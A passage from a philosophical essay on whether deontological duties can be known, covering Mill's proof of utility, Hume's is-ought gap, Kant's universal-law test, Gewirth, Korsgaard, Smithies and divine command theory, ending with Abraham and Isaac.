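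He does not accept Mill's conclusion, because he doubts that everyone is committed to valuing the same thing. Rogers (2013), in *The Schadenfreude Objection to Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's Defense of Mill's Principle of Utility*, quotes his suspicion that some people value happiness in itself, some value rational nature, and many others value something else. If desires are like perceptions, each of these people has some evidence that what they value is valuable, and happiness is only one of those things.

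Orsi points out that the argument does not show that desire is the *only* evidence of what is desirable. Even if nobody minded people destroying trees for fun, there might be other evidence that it was undesirable. Also, not every impulse counts as a desire of the right kind. Mill described people at the edge of a precipice who feel a strong urge to jump, although falling does not appear good to them. Orsi argues that such urges are not real desires. If so, an observer cannot tell what appears good to a person just from what she does or feels driven to do.

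The comparison with sight also changes what the evidence is. Sayre-McCord says the evidence is the content of the experience, not the fact that someone had it. The woman's evidence that happiness is good is that it appears good to her. A psychologist who surveys a thousand people learns that happiness appears good to them, but this gives him evidence that it is good only if he has reason to trust such appearances. This view is very close to Huemer's principle about intuitions, so it offers a deontologist more evidence of the same general kind as her intuitions, not an independent check on them.

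### From wanting to duty

More than a century before Mill wrote, David Hume noticed that writers on morality move without explanation from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. He asked them to justify this step, because he could not see how the second kind of statement could be deduced from the first.

Even if a survey found that almost everyone wants other people to keep their promises, it would not follow that anyone ought to keep one. It would follow if people ought to do whatever almost everyone wants them to do, but this is a moral premise, and a bad one. Almost everyone in a town might want an unpopular family to leave, but that would not oblige the family to go.

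Hume was writing about deduction, but evidence can support a conclusion without entailing it. Smoke is evidence of fire, although there can be smoke without fire. But to learn that widespread desires are a sign of duties, someone would need a separate way to recognise duties. Similarly, zoologists had to find kidneys in animals with spines before they could infer from an animal's spine that it had kidneys.

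Kant, like Mill, was certain that everyone wants to be happy, and he said so in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*. But he classed the rule of prudence, which tells people how to become happy, as a hypothetical imperative, an instruction that applies to a person because of something she wants. "Save for your old age" is good advice to someone who wants to be comfortable later. Since everyone wants happiness, advice about how to get it is relevant to everyone, but it is still advice about means. A duty, as Kant understood it, applies to a person whatever she wants. He also thought that a moral law must hold for all rational beings and so could not rest on experience of human nature, and he tried to derive it from reason.

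Prichard thought that Kant's hypothetical imperatives were not really imperatives. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, he explained why facts about our wants so easily seem to answer moral questions. Someone who asks why she should take a medicine is usually unwilling to take it, and when she hears that it will cure her, she becomes willing and stops asking. Someone who asks why she should keep a promise when doing so would disadvantage her is unwilling too. If we show her that keeping it will get her something she wants, she will probably stop asking, but we will only have made her willing, as a bribe would have.

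Prichard held that an "ought" can be derived only from another "ought". Even if happiness is good in itself, a consequentialist needs to claim that what is good ought to exist. Prichard rejected this claim because he thought that "ought" applies only to actions. He also pointed out that if hurting other people is wrong because pain is bad, then hurting oneself should be wrong for the same reason. Yet we would call someone who needlessly hurt herself foolish, not wrong. Consequentialists can reply that she does act wrongly, and that we hesitate to say so because blaming her would do no good. But they still need a principle that connects what is good with what people ought to do. In step 5 of his proof, Mill assumes such a principle.

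Rogers also points out that some people enjoy other people's misfortunes. If their desire for happiness is evidence that whatever causes it is desirable, then it is evidence that misfortunes are desirable. Rogers avoids this result by denying that the causes of good things are good, and he concludes that Mill has shown at most that it is good to be happy, not that anyone ought to make people happy. This conclusion seems too pessimistic, since a consequentialist can judge a misfortune by all its effects, including the victim's misery. But she then relies on the principle that people ought to produce the best balance of effects, and Mill's facts about desire are no evidence for that principle.

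### How people actually reach an "ought"

Whether or not the step from "is" to "ought" is valid, people take it all the time. Jonathan Evans and Shira Elqayam, two psychologists, review their experiments on it in *How and why we reason from is to ought* (2018). In one of their examples, Tom is cooking an Italian dinner for his wedding anniversary, and it will taste better if he uses olive oil from a certain small town. Most people agree that Tom ought to use that oil. Evans and Elqayam think they reach this answer in four stages, mostly without noticing:

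1. The oil will make the dinner taste better.
2. A better taste is good, given what Tom is trying to do.
3. So using the oil is good.
4. So Tom should use it.

They tested the stages by adding information that should interfere with one of them. Some participants learned that the oil was past its date, which breaks the causal link. In another version, Tom would have an allergic reaction, which makes the result bad. In another, the producers' intensive farming harmed the environment, which brings in a conflicting norm. Each addition made people less confident that Tom should use the oil.

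In a later experiment, participants read about Ben, an anthropologist working with a tribe whose religious beliefs forbid so much fruit and so many vegetables that scurvy is common. They rated how strongly it followed that Ben must get the tribe to eat more of these foods, and that he must respect their beliefs. They also rated how right or wrong each course would be. Information designed to interfere with the inference weakened people's support for changing the diet, but had no significant effect on their moral judgements about respecting the beliefs. Evans and Elqayam conclude that people infer utilitarian judgements from the value of results, but already have a relevant rule in mind when they make deontological judgements.

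This fits Ross's remark that people who keep their promises are not usually thinking about results. It does not help to justify the rule, since a person can have a false rule in mind as easily as a true one. It does not justify the utilitarian inference either. People naturally infer "he should do it" from "this will make things better", but the experiments cannot show whether this inference is correct in the surgeon's case.

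Evans and Elqayam found the same inference among their own colleagues. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show A, K, 8 and 5, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards that could show whether the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is an 8 on the other" is true. In ordinary logic, the right choice is A and 5, because only an A without an 8 would break the rule, but only about 10% of adults choose these two cards. Some psychologists took the usual answers as evidence that people ought to reason by a different standard, on which those answers are sensible. Others pointed out that the ablest people tend to give the logical answer, and concluded that everyone ought to reason as they do. Both groups had the same data about how people reason, but they needed a further view about whose reasoning to take as a model. In ethics, someone who surveys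 desires must also decide whose desires to trust.

### Caring about how things happen

So far, the evidence about desires has seemed to favour consequentialists, who at least have a use for facts about what people want. But people care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. A woman who enjoys her friend's visits would be hurt to learn that her family had been paying him to come, even if the payment had made the visits no less pleasant. Most people would hate to be killed for their organs, and their death would be only part of the reason. A deontologist could offer such desires as evidence that using a person as a means, or breaking a promise to her, is bad in itself.

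This suggestion is most plausible on an informed-desire theory, on which what is good for a person is what she would want for its own sake if she knew the relevant facts and had thought clearly about them. If someone wants to drink from a glass because she does not know that it contains poison, her desire does not count. The theory therefore excludes many of the bad desires that Moore mentioned, though a well-informed sadist may still want to hurt people. It also makes desires more useful as evidence, because we can tell people the facts and see which desires they still have.

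Such a theory can also count desires about things a person will never experience. Ross's dying man wants his companion to keep the promise, but he will never know whether the promise is kept. Keeping it makes no difference to public trust or to anyone's feelings, yet on an informed-desire theory it can still be good for the dying man. This improves on the reply that broken promises matter because they weaken trust.

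A desire not to be killed as a means gives us only one more thing to value. Suppose a surgeon can save five people by killing one for her organs. Let each death count as a loss of 1, and let being killed as a means add a further loss of *u*. The loss is 1 + *u* if the surgeon operates and 5 if she does not, so a theory that minimizes total loss forbids the operation, other effects aside, only if *u* is greater than 4. We can test whether anyone's desires are that strong. A person for whom *u* is 4 would be indifferent between a 1% chance of being killed for her organs and a 5% chance of dying from an illness, but most people would probably much prefer the first.

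Suppose, though, that people's horror of being used is strong enough, and the surgeon learns that a colleague will kill two people for their organs unless she kills one person for his. If she kills the one, the loss is 1 + *u*. If she refuses, it is 2(1 + *u*), which is larger for any positive *u*. So the theory requires her to use one person as a means to stop someone else from using two. This requirement becomes stronger the more people hate being used, yet a deontologist will usually say that the surgeon must refuse. The same problem arises with promises. If A's desire that the man keep his word is worth *d*, keeping the promise yields 1,000 + *d*. If B would gain slightly more than that from the man's breaking it, the theory implies that he should break it.

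The theory may also give the wrong reason. Suppose two dying men want roses planted on their graves. You have promised one that you will do it, and the other has only told you what he would like. If both want the roses equally, and neither cares about promises as such, an informed-desire theory gives you equally strong reasons to plant roses for each. Ross would say that your promise makes a difference.

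A deontologist can try to use desires in two other ways. She might appeal to the agent's own desire not to be a murderer, which is a desire about what he himself does. But on a theory based on this desire, his reason to spare the victim would be his own good, and a man who lacked the desire would have no similar reason. Returning to the comparison with sight is more promising. When someone hates the thought of being used, perhaps it appears to her that other people *must not* use her, not merely that it would be bad if they did. Her attitude would then be evidence for a duty, just as desire may be evidence of value. But such an attitude is hard to distinguish from a moral intuition, and framing or evolution might distort it just as easily.

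Moral naturalists could try to close the gap by claiming that to be good just *is* to be what people would want on reflection. Moore's open-question argument is a reply to this sort of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains that, according to Moore, even if we have established that we desire to desire something, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

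Naturalists answer that two words can differ in meaning and still pick out the same property. "Water" does not mean "H₂O", but chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Defenders of Moore reply that chemists were looking for whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in rivers and lakes, while being good is not a matter of explaining anything in this way. Philosophers still disagree about this, but even if naturalists are right about goodness, they need a further argument to show that we have a duty to keep a promise when breaking it would do more good.

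### Is deontology worth caring about?

A recent argument against deontology begins with what people care about on reflection, rather than with which acts they would call wrong. It targets *fundamental* deontology, the view that duties do not get their authority from any benefit people get from recognising them. Most consequentialists agree that we should teach children to keep promises, because people who trust each other live better. The disagreement is about rules that leave people worse off overall. The consequentialist asks why anyone would care more about such a rule than about the people.

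Suppose six people know that one of them will be standing on a footbridge and the other five will be in the path of a trolley, but not who will be where. Each has a one in six chance of dying if a passer-by will push the one, and a five in six chance if he will not, so all six have good reason to hope that he is a consequentialist. Or suppose you read in a newspaper that the footbridge case has happened in real life, but don't yet know how it ended. The consequentialist thinks that any decent person would hope that one person died rather than five, even if someone caused that death by pushing, and that many deontologists would agree. She concludes that either consequentialism is true, or morality is something that kind people should regret and work together to get around.

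Deontologists can reply that hoping for an outcome is different from thinking that someone is permitted to bring it about. A patient waiting for a heart may hope that a suitable donor has died in the night, but she does not think that anyone is permitted to kill one for her. Likewise, the newspaper reader learns which outcome she prefers, but she must still ask what the man on the bridge was entitled to. Deontologists can also deny that they care about rules more than people, because the man who keeps his word to A is serving the person to whom he gave it.

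The six people are a harder case. If they had all agreed in advance that the passer-by should push, many deontologists would accept that the six had given up their right to object. But in the usual case nobody has asked them. A man who would have accepted a favourable bet on a horse does not owe the stake if nobody offered him the bet and the horse lost. The consequentialist can answer that it is still strange to insist, supposedly for people's own sake, on a right that each of them would gladly have given up.

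This is a strong point against some rules, such as a taboo on a harmless act that nobody has reason to mind. It is weaker against a duty to A, who may mind a great deal if it is broken. One of the argument's own illustrations also shows a more general limitation. Suppose a demon will torture everyone unless you come to believe that grass is purple, and you have a pill that would make you believe it. You should take the pill, but this is no evidence that grass is purple. Similarly, we might have excellent reasons to want everyone to be a consequentialist even if consequentialism were false.

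To show that deontology is false, the consequentialist needs the further principle that a morality cannot be true if we would predictably regret people following it. Many people will find this plausible, including some deontologists, who then have to weigh it against their conviction that the surgeon may not kill her patient. No survey of desires could establish the principle, because it is a claim about what morality must be like, and people accept it because it seems true to them.

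## Can duties be derived from reason alone?

Prichard's survey of proofs of duty left out those that start from a premise nobody who thinks or acts can reject. If such a proof succeeded, a person would not need intuition to know that promises bind. She and anyone who disagreed with her could check the steps, as they would check a proof in geometry.

### Kant's universal-law test

In the *Groundwork*, Kant denied that experience could supply a law for all rational beings, because such a law must hold necessarily. Experience can show how people act and what usually suits them, but not that anything must be so. It also cannot give us one certain example of a person acting purely on a moral law. A shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else may be honest on principle, or he may only want to keep his customers. Even someone who seems to keep a promise just because she ought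 to may be acting from a hidden fear of disgrace, which observation cannot rule out.

Kant also denied that moral principles are true by definition. He called "vixens are female" *analytic* because the concept of a vixen contains the concept of being female. He thought that something similar is true of advice about means. If a woman fully intends to divide a line in half, and knows that she can do it only by drawing two arcs, then so far as she is rational she intends to draw the arcs. But "do not make false promises" applies to people whatever they intend, and the concept of a rational being does not contain this command. Kant called such claims *synthetic*. On his view, moral principles are therefore synthetic and a priori, which means that neither experience nor the meanings of words can establish them. Intuitionists say that we find such claims self-evident, but Kant looked for an argument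 to support them.

Kant began with the idea of a categorical imperative, a command that applies to people regardless of what they want. Because such a command cannot depend on any particular purpose, Kant thought it could require only that people act on principles fit to be laws for everyone. A person's *maxim* is the principle on which she acts, and Kant's test is that she may act only on a maxim that she could also will to be a universal law.

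His best-known example is a man who needs money:

1. The man states his maxim: "When I am short of money, I will borrow some and promise to repay it, although I know I never will."
2. He imagines a world in which everyone acts on this maxim, as if by a law of nature.
3. In that world, nobody would believe such a promise.
4. So in that world, he could not get money by making one.
5. He would have to will both that his promise should get him the money and that it should be unable to. He cannot consistently will both, so he may not act on the maxim.

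Some maxims pass this test but fail a second one. A prosperous man who resolves never to help anyone can imagine a world in which nobody helps anyone. Kant thought the man still cannot will such a world, because he may need help one day and would have given up all hope of getting it.

Mill complained in *Utilitarianism* that Kant had found no contradiction in immoral maxims, and had shown only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone adopting them. Step 3 describes such a consequence, but Kant was not predicting that it would happen. If the man makes his false promise, other people will not all start doing the same, and he may well get away with it. Kant distinguished between asking whether a false promise is prudent, which requires guessing whether the lie will come out, and asking whether it is right, which he thought someone with no experience of the world could answer. Imagining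 that everyone does the same shows the man that he is making an exception for himself, since his plan works only if other people generally keep their promises.

The test can therefore condemn a false promise that would do no damage to trust. If one of Ross's two dying men makes the other a promise he does not intend to keep, nobody else will ever know. But if everyone made false promises to the dying, dying people would know that such promises were worthless, so the maxim fails the test.

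Step 3 still relies on the fact that people remember being cheated and become suspicious. If everyone forgot immediately, false promises would keep working no matter how many people made them. Kant accepted that we need experience to apply moral laws to particular cases, but here we need it to find out whether the maxim passes the test. This does not make him a consequentialist, because the fact is not about what this man's promise will bring about. But it means that the rule against false promises does not come from reason alone, and it might not hold for rational beings with very bad memories.

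### Does the test give the right answers?

One common objection is that a person can pass the test by describing his maxim very narrowly. Suppose the borrower's maxim is to make false promises only to red-haired lenders on the first Tuesday in March. If everyone acted on it, most lenders would hardly notice. Kantians reply that this is not really his maxim, because he would have made the same promise to a dark-haired lender on a Wednesday. This reply works against people who add details just to pass the test, but not against a man who is proud of his honesty and really does make false promises only to pay his losses at backgammon. Lenders could not tell which borrowers were in his position, and there would probably be too few of them for anyone to stop lending.

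The test also seems to forbid some harmless acts. Suppose a woman shops at seven in the morning because the shops are empty then. If everyone did this, the shops would be full at seven and her plan would fail, just as the borrower's would, but she is doing nothing wrong. A Kantian can answer that her real maxim is to shop when the shops are quiet, and that everyone could follow it by shopping at different times. But the borrower can similarly say that his real maxim is to get money in whatever way works, and that if nobody believed promises he would find another way. To acquit the woman and condemn the borrower, we need a reason to describe his maxim more specifically than hers. The natural reason is that he is deceiving somebody, but we were supposed to use the test to find out whether deception matters.

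The test also does not settle Ross's case of the 1,001 units, where the man made his promise to A sincerely. Suppose his maxim is to break a promise whenever breaking it would do even slightly more good, after counting any damage to trust. If everyone acted on this maxim, promises would be less dependable, but people could still make them and would have some reason to believe them. A consequentialist could will this maxim as a universal law, so the test does not show that she is wrong.

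Allen Wood's notes to his translation of the *Groundwork* suggest that Kant came to rely on the test less than readers often suppose. In his later *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant connected only the duty to help others with the test. He derived the other fifteen ethical duties he listed there from the principle that we must treat humanity as an end in itself. In the same book, he denied that it is possible or necessary to prove that people ought to keep their promises, a view close to Prichard's.

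The most famous objection concerns a would-be murderer who asks you where your friend is hiding. In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, Kant insisted that lying to the murderer would be wrong. He added that a lie might turn out badly, because if you say your friend is not at home and he has slipped out unnoticed, the murderer may leave and meet him in the street. This is weak support for the rule against lying, since telling the truth is usually much more dangerous for the friend.

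The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Right to Lie* (1986) that Kant's test permits lying to the murderer. A murderer normally assumes that you don't know his plan. So even if everyone lied to murderers, he would think you had taken him for an ordinary visitor, and he would believe you. This answers the objection if the murderer hides his purpose. If he announces it, he will expect a lie, and the maxim seems to fail. But it is hard to believe that his frankness makes it wrong to lie to him.

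All of these objections judge the test by whether its results match our verdicts about particular cases. Kant warned that we cannot prove a principle correct by showing that it seems to fit wherever we apply it, and he could have said that a poor fit does not refute it. But his defenders usually reply by restating a maxim until the test gives the verdict they expected. If they choose how to describe a maxim this way, their knowledge of what is right comes partly from the verdicts they already held.

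### The fact of reason

Someone who agreed about what the test forbids could still ask why she should obey it. In the first two parts of the *Groundwork*, Kant claimed only to have shown what duty requires if it exists. In the third part he tried to justify the moral law by arguing from the freedom of a rational will. Three years later, in *The Critique of Practical Reason*, he wrote that no deduction can prove the moral law, but that it is still "firmly established of itself". In his view, people become aware of it as soon as they form maxims, and they cannot derive it from anything they knew before. He called this awareness a "fact of reason". Schoenecker, in *Why There Is No Fact of Reason in the Groundwork*, argues that the fact of reason replaces the earlier justification.

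Kant gave the example of a man who says he cannot resist his lust. If he knew he would be hanged right after satisfying it, he would certainly resist. If his ruler instead threatened to hang him unless he gave false evidence against an honest man, he might not be sure he would refuse, but Kant thought he would have to admit that he could. He judges that he can refuse because he is aware that he ought to.

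Many readers have found this disappointing. Kleingeld (2010), in *Moral consciousness and the ‘fact of reason’*, reports that Paul Guyer called it "footstamping" and Wood called it "moralistic bluster". Others thought that Kant was claiming the same sort of insight as intuitionists do. He did say that the moral law is "not based on any intuition", but he used "intuition" to mean the direct awareness of an object, as in perception. On his account, people do not infer the moral law from anything else, so their awareness of it is still very similar to one of Ross's intuitions.

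Kleingeld defends Kant against the further charge that he argued in a circle, from the moral law to freedom and back. On her account, he had already argued that a will is free if and only if the moral law applies to it. He then began with a person's belief that she is under an obligation, without assuming that the belief is true. From this belief she learns that she is free, and because she is free, the law does apply to her. The argument is not circular on this reading, but the step from the belief to freedom is doubtful. The man in the example is confident that he could refuse because he believes that he ought to, so if that belief may be an illusion, his confidence may be one too.

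Kleingeld also discusses a proposal that Kant's word *Factum* means "deed", which was its first meaning in the German of his time. The fact of reason would then be reason's activity in making people aware of obligation. Ross, by contrast, thought that people discover duties that hold independently of their thinking. But a sceptic can still ask why she should accept a law just because her own reason produces it. If Kant needs an intuition here, he seems to need only one, whereas Ross needed one for each kind of duty. This is an advantage only if the duties follow from that one law, but the duty to keep a sincere promise does not seem to.

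### From needing freedom to having a right to it

Alan Gewirth, another American philosopher, wanted an argument with no moral starting point at all. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts herself unless she accepts that all other agents have certain rights. She has to go through the argument from her own point of view:

1. I am doing something for a purpose.
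2. So I regard this purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
3. I cannot generally achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being, which includes such things as life and health.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods. I must have them.
5. So I must claim a right to them, which means that other people ought at least not to interfere with them.
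6. My reason for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
7. So I must accept that every other agent with purposes has the same right.

"Good" in step 2 does not have to mean morally good, since a burglar regards the silver as good in this sense. Step 6 is meant to stop someone from claiming the right for a reason that applies only to her, such as her intelligence. If she did, she would have to say that being stupid would leave her with no right to freedom, although she would need it just as much. Step 7 then applies a principle like Sidgwick's axiom of justice. If the argument works, it supports a duty not to kill. Gewirth thought it also supports duties not to lie and to keep promises, because people who are deceived or let down become less able to achieve their purposes.

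Most critics have attacked step 5. Gewirth defended it by arguing that I can't consistently deny it. If I deny that other people ought to leave my freedom alone, I must accept that they may take it away. But then I accept that I may be left without freedom, which contradicts my belief that I must have it.

But "I must have freedom" does not contradict "they may take it away", because the first is about what I need for my purposes and the second is about what other people are permitted to do. Suppose two travellers in a desert find enough water for one. Each must have it to survive, but neither contradicts himself if he admits that the other may drink it. He can try to get there first without thinking that the other does wrong by trying too. Bernard Williams made the related criticism in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an agent who does not make a rule forbidding interference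 has not made one permitting it, since she need not be making rules for other people at all.

Gewirth replied that the right in step 5 is prudential, not yet moral. It means that, from the standpoint of my own purposes, other people ought to leave me alone. This makes step 5 easier to accept, but it weakens step 7. I must now accept only that, from the standpoint of *your* purposes, I ought to leave you alone. An egoist can agree with that and ignore it, just as a chess player can agree that, from her opponent's standpoint, she ought to leave her queen undefended.

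To reach a duty, the egoist must also accept that other people's needs give *her* reasons. Sidgwick thought that this required a fundamental intuition. Gewirth's argument seems to depend on an intuition about what people's needs require of others, at either step 5 or step 7, although it doesn't rely on intuitions about promises or killing.

### From valuing something to valuing humanity

Korsgaard starts from a person's own reasons, as Gewirth does, but she tries to show that anyone who has reasons must value humanity. Her 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, begin from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, a person needs some idea of who she is. Korsgaard calls this her *practical identity*, a description under which she values herself and thinks her life worth living, such as being a mother, a Catholic or a psychiatrist. These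 identities give her both reasons and obligations, because there are things she could not do and still be that person. For example, a psychiatrist does not reveal her patients' secrets.

So far, this makes obligations depend on how people happen to see themselves. A gangster may see himself as a loyal member of his gang. Korsgaard therefore asks why any of these identities should matter to the person who has them:

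1. A person cannot act without treating something as a reason.
2. She has reasons only because she has some practical identity.
3. She needs a practical identity because she is human, that is, an animal that reflects on its desires. This need does not come from being a mother or a psychiatrist.
4. So if she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must also treat her humanity as one.
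5. So she must value her own humanity if she is to act at all.

One objection is that something can be a condition of value without being valuable. A sandwich may matter to a man only because he is hungry, but it does not follow that his hunger is valuable. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) accepts that many readers could not see why this step follows, and she now thinks she can do without the general principle. She says that valuing a person normally means treating what matters to that person as worth pursuing. So someone who pursues things only because they matter to her already values herself. This is a better argument, since nobody values hunger in that way, but it does not yet show that such a person must value anyone else.

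In the lectures, Korsgaard argued for this further step by claiming that reasons are public, like the meanings of words. If you ask a stranger who is tormenting you how he would like it if someone did the same to him, he cannot treat your words as mere noise. He has to recognise that you are a person and that you have a reason for him to stop. He probably does have to recognise this much. But a chess player can understand that her opponent has a reason to attack her queen without having any reason to let him take it. To get a duty, we need the claim that each person's humanity gives reasons to everyone. Many people will accept this claim, but they don't seem to infer it from anything about how agents must think.

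People who accept the argument also draw different conclusions from it. Kant thought only beings capable of morality are ends in themselves, whereas Korsgaard now thinks we must value all sentient animals this way. The argument also does not settle what to do when obligations conflict. Korsgaard allows that a person's obligations as a human being may conflict with those of the person's other identities, and that the more fundamental obligations do not always take priority.

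David Enoch objects to any attempt to derive duties from what it is to be an agent. Even if nobody can be an agent without valuing humanity, Enoch argues, someone could reply that he doesn't care about being an agent and is content to be a "shmagent", who is as much like an agent as possible but does not value humanity. Similarly, if you tell a man that his bishop can move only diagonally, he can answer that he is not playing chess. You would then have to give him a reason to play chess, and the rules of chess do not provide one.

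The usual reply is that people cannot stop being agents the way they can stop playing chess, because even asking for a reason to be an agent is acting as one. This puts Enoch's character in an awkward position, but it does not show that the rules he cannot escape have any authority. Someone forced to play chess all his life could still wonder whether he had any real reason to try to win.

*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* offers a different reply, that agency could give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This is plausible in some cases. A man who became a father by accident has reasons to feed his child, even if he had no reason to become a father. But we accept this example because we already think fathers ought to feed their children. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where agency's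 rules get their authority, and so have overestimated Enoch's objection. That may be right, but Korsgaard then needs a convincing account of this authority. If she can only say that the rules seem authoritative to anyone who reflects on them, she is relying on an intuition.

### Deducing a moral conclusion from a description

All these arguments are meant to connect duties with something that every rational agent must accept. A more direct approach is to deny that there is a gap between "is" and "ought". In *Moral Knowledge by Deduction*, Smithies returns to Harman's example of children burning a cat, and supposes that they are torturing it just for fun. He thinks that someone who knows this can deduce that the children are doing something wrong, without the further premise that it is always wrong to torture cats for fun.

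The obvious objection is that she has assumed this premise without stating it. Smithies replies with a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. Suppose someone accepts "A" and "if A, then B". If they also needed a premise saying that B follows from these two, they would need another saying that B follows from all three, and so on without end. So people must be able to make some inferences without a premise that licenses them. These need not be inferences of formal logic. Anyone can infer that a ball is coloured from the fact that it is red, although the inference is not valid in virtue of its logical form.

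It remains to say which inferences are good. It is not enough that the conclusion must be true if the premise is. A glass of water necessarily contains oxygen, but an ancient scientist could not have deduced this. Smithies also denies that the meanings of moral words are enough, because a sadist who sees nothing wrong with torturing cats may understand the word "wrong" perfectly well. Instead he uses the idea of *evidential entailment*. A premise N evidentially entails a conclusion M if no evidence could ever make N more probable than M. In symbols, for every possible body of evidence *e*,

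P(M | *e*) ≥ P(N | *e*).

"It is red" evidentially entails "it is coloured". "It is water" does not evidentially entail "it contains oxygen", because an ancient scientist had good evidence that something was water but none that it contained oxygen. Smithies holds that "they are torturing a cat for fun" evidentially entails "they are doing something wrong".

If he is right, a person can also prove general principles without observing anything. She supposes that somebody is torturing a cat for fun, deduces that that person is acting wrongly, and concludes that anyone who tortures a cat for fun acts wrongly. Mathematicians often reason from a supposition in the same way.

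Promises are harder, because "he broke his promise" does not entail "he did something wrong". He may have been saving a drowning child. If we add that he had no good reason to break it, the premise is no longer purely non-moral. If we try to list every possible excuse in non-moral terms, the list never ends. Smithies answers that people know more facts than they could ever list. Someone sitting in her office knows that there are no elephants, zebras or waterfalls in it. In the same way, she may know that her friend was not saving a child or doing anything else that would excuse him. This is true, but she must also take the drowning child to be relevant and the colour of her friend's shirt to be irrelevant. A follower of Ross could use the method more easily, because he would infer only that the friend had a pro tanto duty to keep his promise, and on Ross's view every promise creates such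 a duty.

Smithies claims that his theory explains why moral knowledge depends on other knowledge. If a reliable witness tells the onlooker that the teenagers are only acting in a play, she no longer knows that they are doing wrong, even if they really are torturing the cat. He thinks this loss of knowledge is hard to explain if her knowledge didn't rest on inference. But Prichard can explain it too, since he holds that people recognise an obligation only once they know the relevant facts.

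The method is least helpful where people disagree. From the same description of Ross's case, Ross would infer that the man ought to keep his promise to A, and a consequentialist would infer that he ought to help B. Each may find the inference as natural as the one from "red" to "coloured". At most one is right, but Smithies offers no general test for telling which, and he thinks it is unreasonable to demand one. His main argument is that we can explain our moral knowledge best if some inferences of this kind are good. Someone who is unsure whether promises count apart from their results can only ask herself whether the conclusion seems to follow, so she relies on an intuition about an inference instead of one about a principle. The proof about cats relies on the same kind of intuition, since anyone who doubts the principle will also doubt the step from "he is torturing a cat for fun" to "he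 is acting wrongly".

Smithies's view is also more demanding than Huemer's, on which a person has some justification for believing whatever seems true to her. Smithies thinks a perfectly rational person would be certain of every necessary moral truth, but that we can be rational by ordinary standards without coming close. If he is right, and there is a truth about whether promises matter in themselves, then either Ross or Sidgwick fell short of perfect rationality despite years of careful thought, though we can't use his theory to determine which.

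## Can revelation supply the knowledge?

Many religious believers would say that God has told people their duties, so nobody has to derive them from reason. According to *divine command theory*, duties are God's commands or depend on them. If so, people might learn their duties by being told, as a new employee learns the rules of an office. The theory counts as deontological because God could forbid an act whatever its results.

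This proposal claims both that God's command makes an act a duty and that people learn of the duty from the command. An officer's order to march at dawn gives the soldiers a new duty, whereas a doctor's order to stop smoking informs a patient of a danger that already existed. On one reading of the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, the commandments in scripture are more like the doctor's order. Philip Quinn, by contrast, thought that God's commands cause all our moral obligations. But Danaher's *In Defence of the Epistemological Objection to Divine Command Theory* quotes him as saying that the theory makes no claim about how people come to know what God has commanded.

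Only the second claim is about knowledge. It is also the one that fits intrinsic rightness. If God's command is the only thing that makes an act a duty, then the kind of act it is does not make it right.

### Does God command acts because they are right?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can ask the same about duties. If God commands honesty because it is already a duty, God's word is like an expert's. It may be excellent evidence, but a listener needs some reason to think the speaker is well informed and truthful.

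If honesty is a duty only because God commands it, God cannot be mistaken about it. But it seems that God could then have made it a duty to torture children. Robert Adams, the best-known recent defender of divine command theory, replies that God is loving by nature and would never command this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) explains that theories like his usually account only for obligation, so God's justice and kindness need not depend on his commands. This is a good reply, but it means a person must recognise justice and kindness as good before she can tell that a being deserves to be called God. She may not need to know any duties to do this.

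Some believers hold that all duties follow from one basic duty to obey God. They cannot have learned this duty from a command, because someone who doubts that she ought to obey God will have the same doubt about an order to obey him. Adams avoids the problem by claiming that being wrong just *is* being contrary to a loving God's commands, much as water is H₂O. But part of his argument for this is that it fits what people already believe about wrongness, including that torturing someone for fun is wrong. Anyone who accepts the theory for this reason relies on moral judgements she did not get from it.

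### Abraham and the voice

In Genesis, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and Abraham has already taken up the knife when God stops him. Jews, Christians and Muslims have traditionally praised his obedience, but Kant thought he should have refused. In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), Kant suggested that Abraham should have replied, "That I ought not to kill my good son is quite certain," because Abraham could never be certain that the voice was God's.

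Kant's reason was that people cannot recognise an infinite being through their senses. *Three Perspectives on Abraham's Defense against Kant's Charge of Immoral Conduct* (Palmquist and Rudisill, 2009) compares this to looking at two railway tracks, one a thousand miles long and the other endless. A person standing far from either end could not tell which was which. An experience of overwhelming power might likewise come from God, a demon or a hallucination. A miracle would not show that the source was God, because it is evidence of power and not of goodness.

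Kant's test therefore works in only one direction. If a voice commands something wrong, it is not God's, but if it commands something permissible, it may still be the hearer's imagination. Suppose that Abraham is 90% sure, before he hears the order, that God is speaking. He thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that God would order him to kill an innocent child, and one chance in 20 that an impostor or a delusion would. Once he hears the order, the probability that the voice is God's should fall to

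(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15.

The result depends mainly on the one-in-1,000 figure, which reflects Abraham's belief that a good God would hardly ever order such a thing. If he thought God was as likely to order it as an impostor would be, he would remain 90% sure.

Aquinas held that God, as lord of life and death, may justly take any life, so in killing Isaac, Abraham would have been carrying out a sentence, not committing murder. But this defence works only if the order came from God. Kant made the same point about an inquisitor who puts a heretic to death. The Jewish Theological Seminary's *What Did Abraham Actually Know?* adds that a person can misunderstand God's words.

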